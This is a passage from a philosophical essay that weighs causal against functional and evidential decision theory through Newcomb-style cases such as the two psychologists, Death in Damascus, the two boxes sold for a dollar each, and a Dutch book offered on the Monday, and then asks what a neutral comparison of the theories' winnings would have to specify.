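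So you should take one box if the critical point came before the forecast, and both if it came after. The commenter finds it plausible that our dispositions change during our lives, so that different decisions have different critical points. But Fisher needs a reason to put the critical point before the forecast. If the reason is that people who do so end up richer, he is relying on the wealth argument, which his theory was supposed to support.

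### Should a theory recommend itself?

FDT's defenders reply that a causal decision theorist who separates acts from agents still has a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that we would expect the correct decision theory "to endorse its own use", but by CDT's own standard, its followers should stop using it for some future choices if they can.

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist offers you $1,000 on Monday. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse. Now suppose there are two such psychologists, each 99% accurate, who will both make their offers on Monday 11 May. The first made his forecast on Friday 1 May, and the second will make his on Friday 8 May. You follow CDT. On Wednesday 6 May, you learn all this and can permanently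 change how you will respond.

If you become someone who will refuse the second psychologist's offer, you cause him to expect a refusal. Your expected winnings from him rise from $11,000 to $990,000, so under CDT the change is worth $979,000. Becoming someone who will refuse the first psychologist's offer can't affect what he did on 1 May, so it would lose you $1,000. CDT therefore recommends becoming someone who accepts the first offer and refuses the second, although the offers differ only in the date of the forecast.

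| | Forecast made on 1 May | Forecast made on 8 May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT who doesn't change | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Follower of CDT who changes on 6 May | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Follower of FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The change has to be permanent. If you could undo it on Sunday 10 May, CDT would recommend undoing it to gain another $1,000, and the second psychologist would probably have foreseen this. You learn nothing between Wednesday and Monday that you didn't expect to learn. Yet on Wednesday, CDT recommends paying up to almost $979,000 to prevent yourself from making the choice it recommends on Monday.

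Some causal decision theorists accept this result. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess did so in a 2004 paper and James Joyce in conversation in 2015. Both hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. A causal decision theorist can explain why the recommendation changes, since on Wednesday you can still influence the second forecast and on Monday you can't. Similarly, governments may do well to make themselves unable to pay ransoms, even if paying would be best once someone has taken a hostage.

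Yudkowsky and Soares also use advance commitments to argue that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion in a way that matters for decisions. Suppose that, before the forecast, you offer a follower of CDT a chance to bind herself to take one box and, before the cancer develops, a chance to bind herself not to smoke. She accepts the first offer, since it makes her likely to find the million, and rejects the second, since it would not improve her health. She can agree that the problems differ before the forecast but say that the difference no longer exists by the time she chooses.

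In one respect, the demand for self-endorsement is more neutral than most ways of comparing winnings, because the calculation on 6 May uses CDT's own formula for expected utility rather than a rival's. The result is awkward for CDT even without any appeal to FDT.

In other respects the demand isn't neutral. MacAskill would deny that a correct criterion of rightness has to recommend itself as a decision procedure, for the same reason that a chess player needn't think only about checkmate. No outcome-based theory recommends itself in every situation. If someone is about to start burning followers of FDT at the stake, FDT recommends adopting another theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems, and the two sides disagree about which problems are fair. In problems that are fair by the causal decision theorist's definition, no theory's followers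 earn more on average than CDT's, so CDT never recommends abandoning itself there either.

A bad theory can also pass the test. Alphabetical decision theory, which picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, recommends keeping itself if the options are called "keep" and "switch". Self-endorsement could therefore be at most a necessary condition for a correct theory.

The psychologists still differ from someone who burns followers of FDT. The second psychologist doesn't care which theory you follow, only whether you will take the $1,000. He gives CDT's followers a reason to want to act differently in the future, whereas someone who burns FDT's followers only gives them a reason to avoid that label. This makes the result more troubling for a theory about how to act. But on its own, the result shows only that it pays to abandon CDT before a forecast, as global CDT already implies.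 It leaves open whether taking the money on Monday is irrational.

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of cooperation in a different way, by keeping CDT and changing the agent's desires. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he describes two prisoners, Twinky and her clone, who must each decide whether to confess. The table shows their sentences.

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
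|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 year each | Twinky 10 years, clone 0 |
| Twinky confesses | Twinky 0 years, clone 10 | 5 years each |

Whatever her clone does, Twinky gets a shorter sentence if she confesses, so if she cares only about her own sentence, CDT tells her to confess. The clone reasons the same way, and they each serve 5 years. Now suppose Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, and so wants to minimise the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way. So CDT now allows her to stay silent, and recommends it if there is any chance that her clone will. Schwarz thinks this helps explain why evolution need not have favoured irrational choices, since it could have given us concern for others instead. Pride can similarly lead an agent who follows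 CDT to refuse blackmailers.

Caring about others also makes Twinky easier to exploit. Suppose two people each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Against a stranger who will certainly defect, someone who cares equally about both of them still cooperates and gets nothing, because their total is then $1,001,000 instead of $2,000. A follower of FDT who wants only money defects and gets $1,000, because the stranger's choice doesn't depend on hers. The more generous person may be satisfied with the result, but her desires lead her to a different choice than FDT does.

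Schwarz concedes that his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One could give her a strong distaste for picking up the extra $1,000, but then she would no longer want what the two-boxer wants, and we would learn little about their theories by comparing their winnings. Schwarz replies that situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise in worlds like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, partly because they are also concerned with designing AI systems. They expect such systems to face Newcomb-like problems often, since programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

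How much a problem's rarity matters depends on what we are asking. Barnett notes that someone choosing a theory to program into an AI system may ignore problems the system will never face. A theory of ideal rationality must cover those problems too. Schwarz's reply is therefore a good one for an engineer, but it doesn't show whether taking both boxes is rational.

### An argument over the word "rational"

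In June 2026, the blog Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. It mainly objects that FDT is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that the ones it supposedly gives are implausible. It also draws on the distinction between acts and agents, saying that decision theories are about which decisions are wise when you make them and "are not theories about the desirable dispositions to have" or about how to program an AI.

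The post adds that the wealth argument begs the question by ignoring the difference between beneficial dispositions and rational ones. If blackmailers leave defiant people alone, FDT's critics can agree that being defiant is beneficial and still say that you should pay once you have the letter. FDT's defenders reject this distinction, but the post says they still need to give an argument against it.

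One commenter replied that if the blogger could win by definition, he had no reason to write the rest of the post. The commenter has a point, since saying that decision theory is about acts doesn't tell us which acts are rational, and FDT's defenders claim that one-boxing is a rational act. But the charge of begging the question doesn't depend on the definition. It requires only that a beneficial disposition could lead to irrational acts, which the wealth argument doesn't rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on a definition when they say they prefer to "reserve the word 'rational'" for decision procedures that our best theory endorses.

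Nine days later, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied tried to end the dispute by letting the critics keep the word "rational". LessWrong is a forum where people have developed theories like FDT. Schmied says everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance to refuse blackmail if you can. He suggests committing yourself now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to bind yourself to do. He calls this "the great commitment" and compares it to deciding to get up early, which can make you do it even if you don't feel like it in the morning. Someone who has made the great commitment acts as FDT recommends, even in Bomb, but can admit that she is acting irrationally.

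Schmied argues that his proposal covers cases that global CDT misses. Suppose a predictor asks you for $100 because the trillionth digit of pi is odd. She says truthfully that if it had been even, she would have given you $10,000, provided she expected you to pay if it was odd. Someone who didn't know the digit would want to be a payer, since the expected value is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But if you first think about such offers after learning the digit, global CDT evaluates the disposition to pay given what you now know, and it loses you $100, whereas under the great commitment you still pay.

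By CDT's standard, the great commitment is not "tautologically" good, although Schmied says it is. In the example with the two psychologists, making it on 6 May would commit you to refusing both offers. According to CDT, this gains you $979,000 from the second psychologist and loses you $1,000 with the first. That is worth doing if you have no alternative, but committing to refuse only the second offer would be better. The commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky makes the same objection in general terms on Schmied's blog. He says that a follower of CDT who makes such a commitment becomes "Son-of-CDT" rather than a follower of FDT, and still ignores forecasts made before the change.

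Schmied answers that this makes no difference for humans, because nobody has been predicting us accurately enough to tell whether we would later adopt FDT or just make the great commitment. That may well be true, and it supports the great commitment as practical advice, but it doesn't show that CDT and FDT agree about the psychologist who made his forecast on 1 May.

Wei Dai objects to giving up the word "rational". He thinks we should rule out a more elegant account, on which we should always do what is rational, before we accept that we ought to force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied doesn't regard commitment theory as the full truth either. In his series of posts *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he treats it as a starting point and defends the metaphysical claims he thinks the full theory needs.

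In reply to Dai, Schmied suggests that rationality might have two facets, one concerned with choices and the other with commitments. Accepting the second psychologist's $1,000 on Monday 11 May would then be rational in one way and refusing it rational in the other, and you would still have to decide what to do.

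## Can causal decision theory be shown to lose by its own standards?

The dispute over the word "rational" would matter less if followers of CDT lost money by CDT's own standards. An argument that showed this wouldn't beg the question, because it would use only premises that causal decision theorists accept. The best candidates involve choices that you regret as soon as you have made them. Two-boxing doesn't cause this regret, because a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty still thinks she was right to take the other $1,000.

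### An appointment in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced the oldest of these cases. You are in Damascus, and Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted which city you would be in, and he must go there whatever you do. You survive if you are in a different city, but he predicts perfectly. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, survival is worth $1,000 to you and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1.

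Let *d* be your probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, the two options are worth

$$U(\text{stay})=\$1{,}000\times(1-d),\qquad U(\text{flee})=\$1{,}000\times d-\$1$$

Suppose you are 90% sure that you will stay. Then *d* is 0.9, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. You start leaning towards Aleppo, but the more you lean that way, the more likely it is that Death will be there. James Joyce's version of CDT, which builds on a model of deliberation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, has you keep revising your beliefs until the two options are worth the same. That happens when *d* is 0.5005, so you end up 50.05% confident that you will stay and 49.95% that you will flee. You would get the same percentages if survival were worth $1,000,000 and fleeing cost $1,000.

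Joyce says that you may then do either. Frank Arntzenius, whose view is similar, thinks that at that point CDT determines only what you should believe. According to CDT, both options are now worth $499.50, as if you had an even chance of surviving, but you know that you will die wherever you go. These claims are consistent because nearly half of your probability is on Death being in Aleppo, and all of it comes from cases in which you go there too. Under CDT, those cases count in favour of staying.

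Under FDT, you stay, because Death will find you in either city and fleeing costs $1. A follower of CDT who flees about half the time therefore loses about 50 cents more on average. This is a minor problem for CDT, and she could avoid the loss by always staying, which Joyce permits.

### A coin that Death can't predict

Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper *Dicing with Death* makes the problem worse by adding a third option. In Levinstein and Soares's retelling, fleeing is free, and a stranger offers to sell you a coin for $1. Death can predict whether you will buy the coin but not how it will land. You will certainly die without the coin, but if you flip it to choose your city, you have a 50% chance of surviving, so buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499.

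CDT never recommends buying the coin. Staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *d*) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × *d*. These add up to $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more, whatever you believe about Death. *Cheating Death in Damascus* expresses doubt that even "trenchant defenders" of CDT would turn down the coin in real life.

When she chooses, a follower of CDT doesn't accept that turning down the coin is a loss, because she thinks one of the cities gives her at least as good a chance of avoiding Death for $1 less. But once she has left for Aleppo, she is certain that Death is there. By CDT's own calculation, Aleppo is now worth nothing and the coin would have been worth $499. She thinks that staying in Damascus would have been better still, but if she had stayed, she would have thought the same about Aleppo.

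Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, replies that Ahmed's argument depends on what else Death can predict. If CDT leaves you undecided between the cities, something in your head has to break the tie. With the dollar figures above, Schwarz's four cases give these average results.

| Death can predict | Followers of CDT, if they stay undecided | Followers of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
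| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

Only the third row favours EDT, and Schwarz denies that CDT tells you to stay undecided there. If Death can foresee how you will break the tie, being undecided means certain death, while going straight to either city still seems worth $500, so you have a reason to stop being undecided. Resolving to buy the coin isn't stable either. If you are sure that you will buy it, Death could only guess where you would be, and you could save $1 by going straight to Aleppo. Whatever you are inclined to do, CDT favours something else, so it doesn't endorse any of your options.

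Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward", but he finds it less odd than it sounds. Suppose you have to give up both your arms to get the coin. If you are confident that you will do so, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival with your arms intact. He suspects that buying the coin looks rational because we assume that one of the options must be rational, and going straight to either city clearly isn't. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he adds that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong.

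On this reply, CDT gives no advice rather than bad advice, but you still have to go somewhere. Schwarz mentions that one could add a rule for choosing among unstable resolutions, and that resolving to buy the coin comes out best by the most natural measure. This measure scores each resolution by the payoff you would expect after making it, which is how EDT scores acts. A causal decision theorist could reserve it for cases where CDT gives no stable answer. She would then buy Ahmed's coin and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is stable.

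### Climbing Olympus

Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in a footnote to *Cheating Death in Damascus* that some version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, so they offer a more general counterexample. The abstract of the published version describes it as a case "in which the optimal action is causally dominated". In the version they presented at a 2017 workshop, you can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If you die there, you get to talk to the gods, which you value at $1,501. Dying on Olympus is therefore worth $500 overall, and surviving there is worth −$1. Going to Aleppo is free.

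| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is the worst option in each column, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. A follower of CDT goes to one of the cities, dies and gets nothing. Followers of EDT and FDT climb, meet Death and get $500.

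This covers more versions of CDT than the coin does, but it is less neutral, because the case restates Newcomb's problem with higher stakes. A follower of CDT never accepts that she should have climbed. When Death finds her in Damascus, she thinks that going to Aleppo would have saved her and that climbing Olympus would have left her $1 worse off. To call climbing "optimal", you have to let Death's location vary with your choice, and anyone who refuses to let the contents of the opaque box vary that way will refuse here too.

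### Two boxes at a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for a case in which followers of CDT lose money they could have kept. Newcomb's problem isn't such a case, because two-boxers make a profit, and a follower of CDT who expects the opaque box to be empty wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play.

In their example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy. You both believe that her predictions are 75% accurate. So if you buy a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3, and your average result is

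$$0.25\times\$3-\$1=-\$0.25$$

CDT nevertheless recommends buying one. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be your probabilities that she predicted you would buy box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ your probability that she predicted you would buy neither. Box 1 is full unless she predicted you would buy it, and likewise for box 2, so

$$P(\text{box 1 full})+P(\text{box 2 full})=(p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1)=1+p_0\geq 1$$

At least one box therefore has a 50% chance or better of being full. According to CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, and buying it for $1 has an expected gain of at least 50 cents.

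Suppose 200 followers of CDT play. Half of them buy box 1 and half buy box 2. The seller correctly predicts the choices of 75 buyers in each half and wrongly predicts that the remaining 25 will buy the other box. The buyers pay her $200 and find $3 in 50 of the boxes they bought, so they get $150 back and lose 25 cents each on average. Yet each box contained $3 for 100 of the 200 players, which is why CDT values it at $1.50.

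The usual defence of two-boxers is that one whose opaque box was empty did as well as anyone could have done with it. That defence doesn't work for these buyers, because they could all have kept their dollar, whatever was in the boxes.

A follower of CDT expects to gain when she chooses a box, but accepts that she is losing money as soon as she has paid. Knowing which box she picked, she thinks it is worth 75 cents, and by CDT's own formula, buying nothing would have been better. But if she buys nothing, she can similarly say that buying a box would have been better. The table shows what each option is worth under CDT, depending on what she is sure she will do. It assumes that the seller never predicts that someone who buys a box will buy nothing, and that when the seller is wrong about someone who buys nothing, she is equally likely to have predicted either box.

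| What she is sure she will do | Value of buying box 1 | Value of buying box 2 | Value of buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy nothing | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |

She will regret whatever she does, and she will regret buying nothing most, because both boxes are then probably full. So foreseeable regret can't be what makes buying a box irrational. The critic's remaining objection is that buyers lose $0.25 on average, while people who buy nothing lose nothing. But comparing those averages is how EDT ranks acts. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the meaning of "expectations" is disputed between EDT and CDT.

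### Could the buyer toss a coin?

A causal decision theorist might say that the seller could never predict her well enough. If she chose a box by flipping a coin that the seller couldn't predict, whichever box she picked would have a 50% chance of being full, and she would gain 50 cents on average. CDT values the boxes correctly for a buyer like that.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller needs very little accuracy. Suppose she predicts which box people will buy with 55% accuracy and puts $2.10 in the other one. A CDT agent values at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but buyers find only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average, so they lose 5.5 cents on the $1 price. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's moves. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about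 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. Some agents, such as a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read, can't be unpredictable.

CDT also doesn't require the buyer to toss a coin when two boxes seem equally good. She may instead pick the one that comes first in the alphabet, which the seller can predict. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing a coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so CDT would advise against it, and the buyer would be predictable again.

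Another reply appeals to ratifiability: an option is ratifiable if it still looks best once you are sure you will take it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In the table above, no option is, so a causal decision theorist who insists on ratifiability gets no recommendation, much as Schwarz does in the third version of Ahmed's case. If she adds the rule he mentions, she buys nothing, since resolving to buy nothing has the best expected result once she has made that resolution.

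### Twenty cents to avoid the offer

To avoid the dispute about expectations, Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the example into a Dutch book, a set of offers that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them. The simplest way would be to let the buyer return her box for a 20-cent fee. Once she has bought it, she expects to lose 25 cents by keeping it, so she would pay the fee. But if she knew about the fee in advance, she could foresee this and not buy a box.

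They instead put the fee before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will accept this offer, and the buyer cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

A follower of CDT knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday. She treats that future purchase like any other event and, just as an onlooker would, expects to lose 25 cents on it. She therefore pays 20 cents to avoid the purchase. Someone who turned down both offers would have kept her money for certain.

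In a classic Dutch book, the bookmaker knows no more than her victim, but this seller has made a prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and the seller could then sell them without looking inside.

This argument comes closest to meeting CDT's own standard. On Monday, a follower of CDT accepts that paying will lose her 20 cents, because the loss is certain and doesn't depend on how one calculates expected utility. She also accepts that turning down both offers would leave her 20 cents better off whatever is in the boxes. She pays only because she can't trust herself to turn down Tuesday's offer. A follower of EDT who knew she would switch to CDT overnight would pay too, so the trouble comes from Tuesday's choice.

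She will also find it harder to explain why her advice to herself changes. In the example of the two psychologists, the advice changed because one of them made his forecast in between. Here, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that affects the boxes or tells the buyer anything unexpected. On Monday the buyer treats her future purchase as evidence about the boxes, but on Tuesday, when she makes the purchase, CDT requires her to ignore that evidence.

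In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski argues more generally that a bookmaker can exploit followers of CDT whenever it assigns an act a different value from the value you would expect if you learned that you had performed it. If he were right, they could avoid this only by valuing acts as EDT does. But one could accept that they lose money this way and still deny that this makes any of their choices irrational.

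### A tragedy of the commons in one person

Gallow, himself a causal decision theorist, gives the best defence of that position in *Escaping the Cycle*. He doesn't discuss Oesterheld and Conitzer, but his own example is just as awkward for CDT.

You may take one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor who is 80% reliable has put $100 in one of them, a bill for $100 in another and nothing in the third:

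| Predicted choice | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

Whichever box you choose, there is a 10% chance of each of the two wrong predictions, so the average result is $0. You tell an assistant to take A for you. He takes C off the menu and offers to switch you to B for $60. (The prediction is about the box he finally takes.) There is a 10% chance that the predictor expected C, in which case B is $200 worse than A, and a 90% chance that she expected A or B, in which case it is $100 better. So CDT values B above A by

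$$0.9\times\$100-0.1\times\$200=\$70$$

So you pay the $60. If you had first asked for B, the assistant would have offered C for $60, and if you had first asked for C, he would have offered A. You can know all this in advance and still pay each time, so you lose $60 on average. You could have had the same box for free by asking for it first and refusing to switch.

Gallow admits that causal decision theorists can't blame their losses on worse opportunities here, since someone who refuses to switch breaks even on average with the same boxes. He thinks they should accept the result. He says that if you can't bind your future self, your present and future selves are like separate people who can't coordinate. When herders share a pasture, each gains by adding another cow, but they all end up worse off when everyone does. Similarly, your successive selves can each choose rationally and together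 lose money. Gallow calls this an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons".

The comparison fits the Monday offer well, because Monday's self does the best she can given what Tuesday's self will do, and Tuesday's self does what CDT recommends. Causal decision theorists already accept that two rational prisoners can both serve longer sentences than they needed to. If a person's successive selves are like those prisoners, a sure loss doesn't show that any one choice was irrational.

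One person's selves, however, usually have a lot more in common than herders do. Monday's buyer and Tuesday's share the same purse, aims and beliefs about the seller, and we normally expect someone like that to be able to follow a simple plan such as "buy nothing". Gallow allows that rationality may require people to stick to good plans, but says that followers of CDT and EDT could both accept this requirement and so avoid such objections. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz finds that some forms of CDT let you rationally choose a plan that you can't then rationally carry out.

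Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT that does stick to plans. On Tuesday, you follow the policy you would have committed to on Monday. Buying nothing on both days is better than paying 20 cents, so you keep your money. But this version gives an odd result in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans your brain on Friday and you face the boxes on Saturday. If the plan starts from your first decision, you should take one box because on Thursday you would have committed to doing so, but if you had no decision to make about a peppermint, you should take both.

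Gallow also says that defenders of EDT can't fairly object, since their own theory loses money in other sequences of choices, such as Wells's game with the light. But the light gives players new information before they choose, whereas the buyer learns nothing unexpected between Monday and Tuesday. Gallow's defence also takes an argument away from CDT's supporters. He concludes that anyone who accepts it has to give up Wells's argument against EDT, because if bad results from a series of choices don't count against CDT, they don't count against EDT either.

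His defence doesn't cover the single offer of two boxes, because there is only one choice on Tuesday and so no later self to blame for the loss. Buying would also do better on Gallow's own measure of wealth creation, since buying a box destroys 25 cents compared with buying nothing, while buying nothing destroys about $1.63 compared with buying a box. He would have to defend buying a box directly, as Chloe did when she took the envelope that was probably empty.

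The single offer avoids Gallow's defence but relies on an average that causal decision theorists reject. The Monday offer produces a loss they recognise, but it also requires the premise that a rational person's successive choices should fit together. That premise doesn't mention one-boxing, and many causal decision theorists have a reason to accept it. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are themselves Dutch books. Anyone who relies on one of those arguments, especially one about choices made at different times, needs to explain why this Dutch book doesn't count against causal decision theory.

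### Who else keeps the dollar?

None of these cases favours FDT over EDT. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, followers of both theories decline the boxes and the Monday offer. They also buy Ahmed's coin and climb Olympus. Levinstein and Soares therefore need a separate argument against EDT, for which they use a case from Soares and Fallenstein.

You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it is true. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. You get the letter. Under EDT you should pay, because paying is proof that your house is fine. But suppose 100 houses in a town of 1,000 have termites, whichever theory the owners follow. If all the owners follow EDT, the 900 with sound houses get letters and pay $900,000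 between them. If they all follow CDT or FDT, the 100 with termites get letters and nobody pays.

Someone who accepts both this argument and the ones against CDT has reason to reject both older theories, but she need not adopt FDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a modified version of CDT for people who aren't sure which probabilities to use. It judges each option by the probabilities that make it look worst. In their example, you consider one set of probabilities on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. Each box might have only a 25% chance of being full, so buying either could cost you 25 cents on average, and you buy neither. Because you know on Monday that you won't buy a box, you also refuse to pay then.

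Under the same rule, you would buy Ahmed's coin, because going to either city might mean certain death, while the coin is worth $499 wherever Death is. You would also ignore the letter about termites, because paying leaves you $1,000 poorer whether or not you have them. In Newcomb's problem, you would still take both boxes, because doing so is $1,000 better whatever the probability that the opaque box is full.

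## What would a neutral comparison have to specify?

Since a cautious version of CDT avoids the losses that count against the standard one, those losses don't establish FDT, and its defenders still have to compare what the followers of each theory win. Anyone making that comparison has to specify:

1. which problems to include, how often each occurs, and what the players know about this;
2. when two people count as facing the same problem;
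3. the moment from which to count winnings;
4. whether to count what people actually win or what they could expect to win.

A comparison is neutral only if someone can defend all these choices without first assuming CDT or FDT.

### A world that also contains mind readers

With a 99% accurate predictor, Newcomb's problem leaves FDT's followers $979,000 ahead on average. Now add the mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If she is also 99% accurate, CDT's followers average $990,000 from her and FDT's average $10,000, which puts CDT ahead by $980,000. Let *f* be the share of encounters that are with Newcomb's predictor, and suppose the rest are with the mind reader. FDT's followers do better overall if

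$$f\times\$979{,}000>(1-f)\times\$980{,}000,\quad\text{so}\quad f>\tfrac{980}{1959}\approx 50.03\%$$

This assumes that followers of FDT take one box whenever they meet Newcomb's predictor. But if they know that they will keep meeting both characters, they can see that they lose the mind reader's money by taking one box, so they take both boxes if *f* is below 50.03%.

| Share of encounters with Newcomb's predictor | CDT's followers | FDT's followers, unaware of the mind reader | FDT's followers, aware of the mix |
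|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $745,250 | $255,000 | $745,250 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $500,000 | $500,500 |
| 75% | $255,750 | $745,000 | $745,000 |

So the ranking flips only when FDT's followers are misinformed or treat the two encounters as unrelated. Greene argues that any fair test of a theory requires accurate beliefs, because nobody expects a flu treatment to cure people who wrongly believe they have flu. A causal decision theorist can accept that requirement. If the test includes it, FDT's defenders don't need to exclude this mind reader.

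They do need to exclude someone who pays people for following CDT, regardless of what they would choose. FDT's followers couldn't earn her money whichever boxes they chose, so the ranking flips at 50.03% even if they know about her. Greene also excludes her, because he rules out rewards and penalties that refer to the theory a person follows. He says that if someone poisoned every patient who received a new drug, we wouldn't conclude that a placebo works better. This reason doesn't presuppose FDT either, and it would also exclude a demon who kills CDT's followers.

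The comparison must also specify how often each decision problem occurs. If you know where an agent will work, you can use the frequencies it will meet there without assuming which theory is right, but the result applies only to that environment. To say which theory is better in general, you need weights for problems that nobody has ever faced, and it is hard to see where those would come from.

A comparison that gives every problem the same weight has to specify how to divide up the problems, because the division affects the result. If Newcomb's problem and the first mind reader are the only two, CDT leads by an average of $500 an encounter, assuming that FDT's followers don't know about her. If you add Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem, in each of which FDT leads by $979,010, FDT leads by an average of $489,255. But Yudkowsky and Soares say those two are really one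 problem. If you count them once, FDT's average lead falls to $326,003.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) make a more general complaint of this kind, that appeals to "winning" or "good performance" offer very little guidance. They think that either a very wide range of beliefs and decisions counts as rational, or we end up pursuing an objective that has nothing to do with our ultimate goals unless we add substantive assumptions. They conclude that we also need principles that don't rest on performance, such as Occam's razor or the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. Equal weighting is an example of the principle of indifference. Their complaint seems right about the claim that FDT wins in general. It has less force against an engineer who knows which problems her program will face and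 wants it to make money, since she cares about average winnings in that environment.

### Doing at least as well in every problem

A comparison doesn't need to specify how often each problem arises if one theory dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well in every problem of some class and better in at least one. Hintze's *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014) takes its title from this kind of comparison. FDT dominates CDT in the class made up of Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem.

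The result now depends on which cases the class includes. Fred, the dog walker, ends up with $11 if he follows FDT and $20 if he follows CDT, because Alice read about FDT before deciding how much to pay him. Greene's rule about rewards doesn't exclude this case, since Alice would have paid Fred the same whichever theory he followed. If the class includes it, FDT no longer dominates. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test, and he is content to say that an act is rational if it comes from the theory that does best in the case being studied.

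A commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* is more optimistic, and proposes testing decision theories the way programmers test code, with "unit tests", small trials that the code either passes or fails. The commenter would turn each thought experiment into a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and would pass a theory if it picks the strategy with the highest score. The commenter thinks it doesn't matter that the experiments are unrealistic, because a theory that passed them all should also do well in ordinary situations, and claims that FDT passes every test and that other theories don't.

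Writing the problem as a program helps because you have to specify how often a blackmailer makes mistakes and what she does when she makes one. But Schwarz replies that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT fails all the tests in his post. He adds that the tests are hard to run because FDT is still a sketch, while CDT and EDT have precise formulations.

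The programmer also has to decide whether to begin with the forecast or with the boxes already filled. This choice determines which act comes out best, as it does in the optimality theorem. *Coherent Care* argues for beginning with the forecast, on the grounds that an agent is essentially a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose, so it is a mistake to identify a decision problem with a single point of choice. A causal decision theorist can accept this account of agents and still say that when you reach a point of choice, you should ask what you can achieve from there. Neither starting point has a defence that both sides must accept, and the same is true of the three ways of sorting choosers by what they share.

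### When does the counting start?

Greene says that an experiment should start early enough to capture all the effects of whatever it tests. A test of acts should therefore start at the moment of choice, and a test of theories should start when someone can adopt one. This is a good rule and favours neither side, but FDT's defenders may not like how it treats predictions made before you were born. Your decision theory can't have caused such a prediction, so Greene says that an experiment on these cases tests whatever produced you, not how rationally you decide.

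Suppose the forecast was made a century ago, and we now assign people to follow FDT or CDT by a lottery that the predictor couldn't have foreseen. Full boxes will be equally common in the two groups, so FDT's followers will average $1,000 less. If we had instead assigned the theories before the forecast, and the predictor had known who would follow which, FDT's followers would average $979,000 more. FDT recommends one-boxing in both cases, if its followers think the forecast depends on their decision function. Greene's method supports that advice only when people are assigned their theory before the forecast is made.

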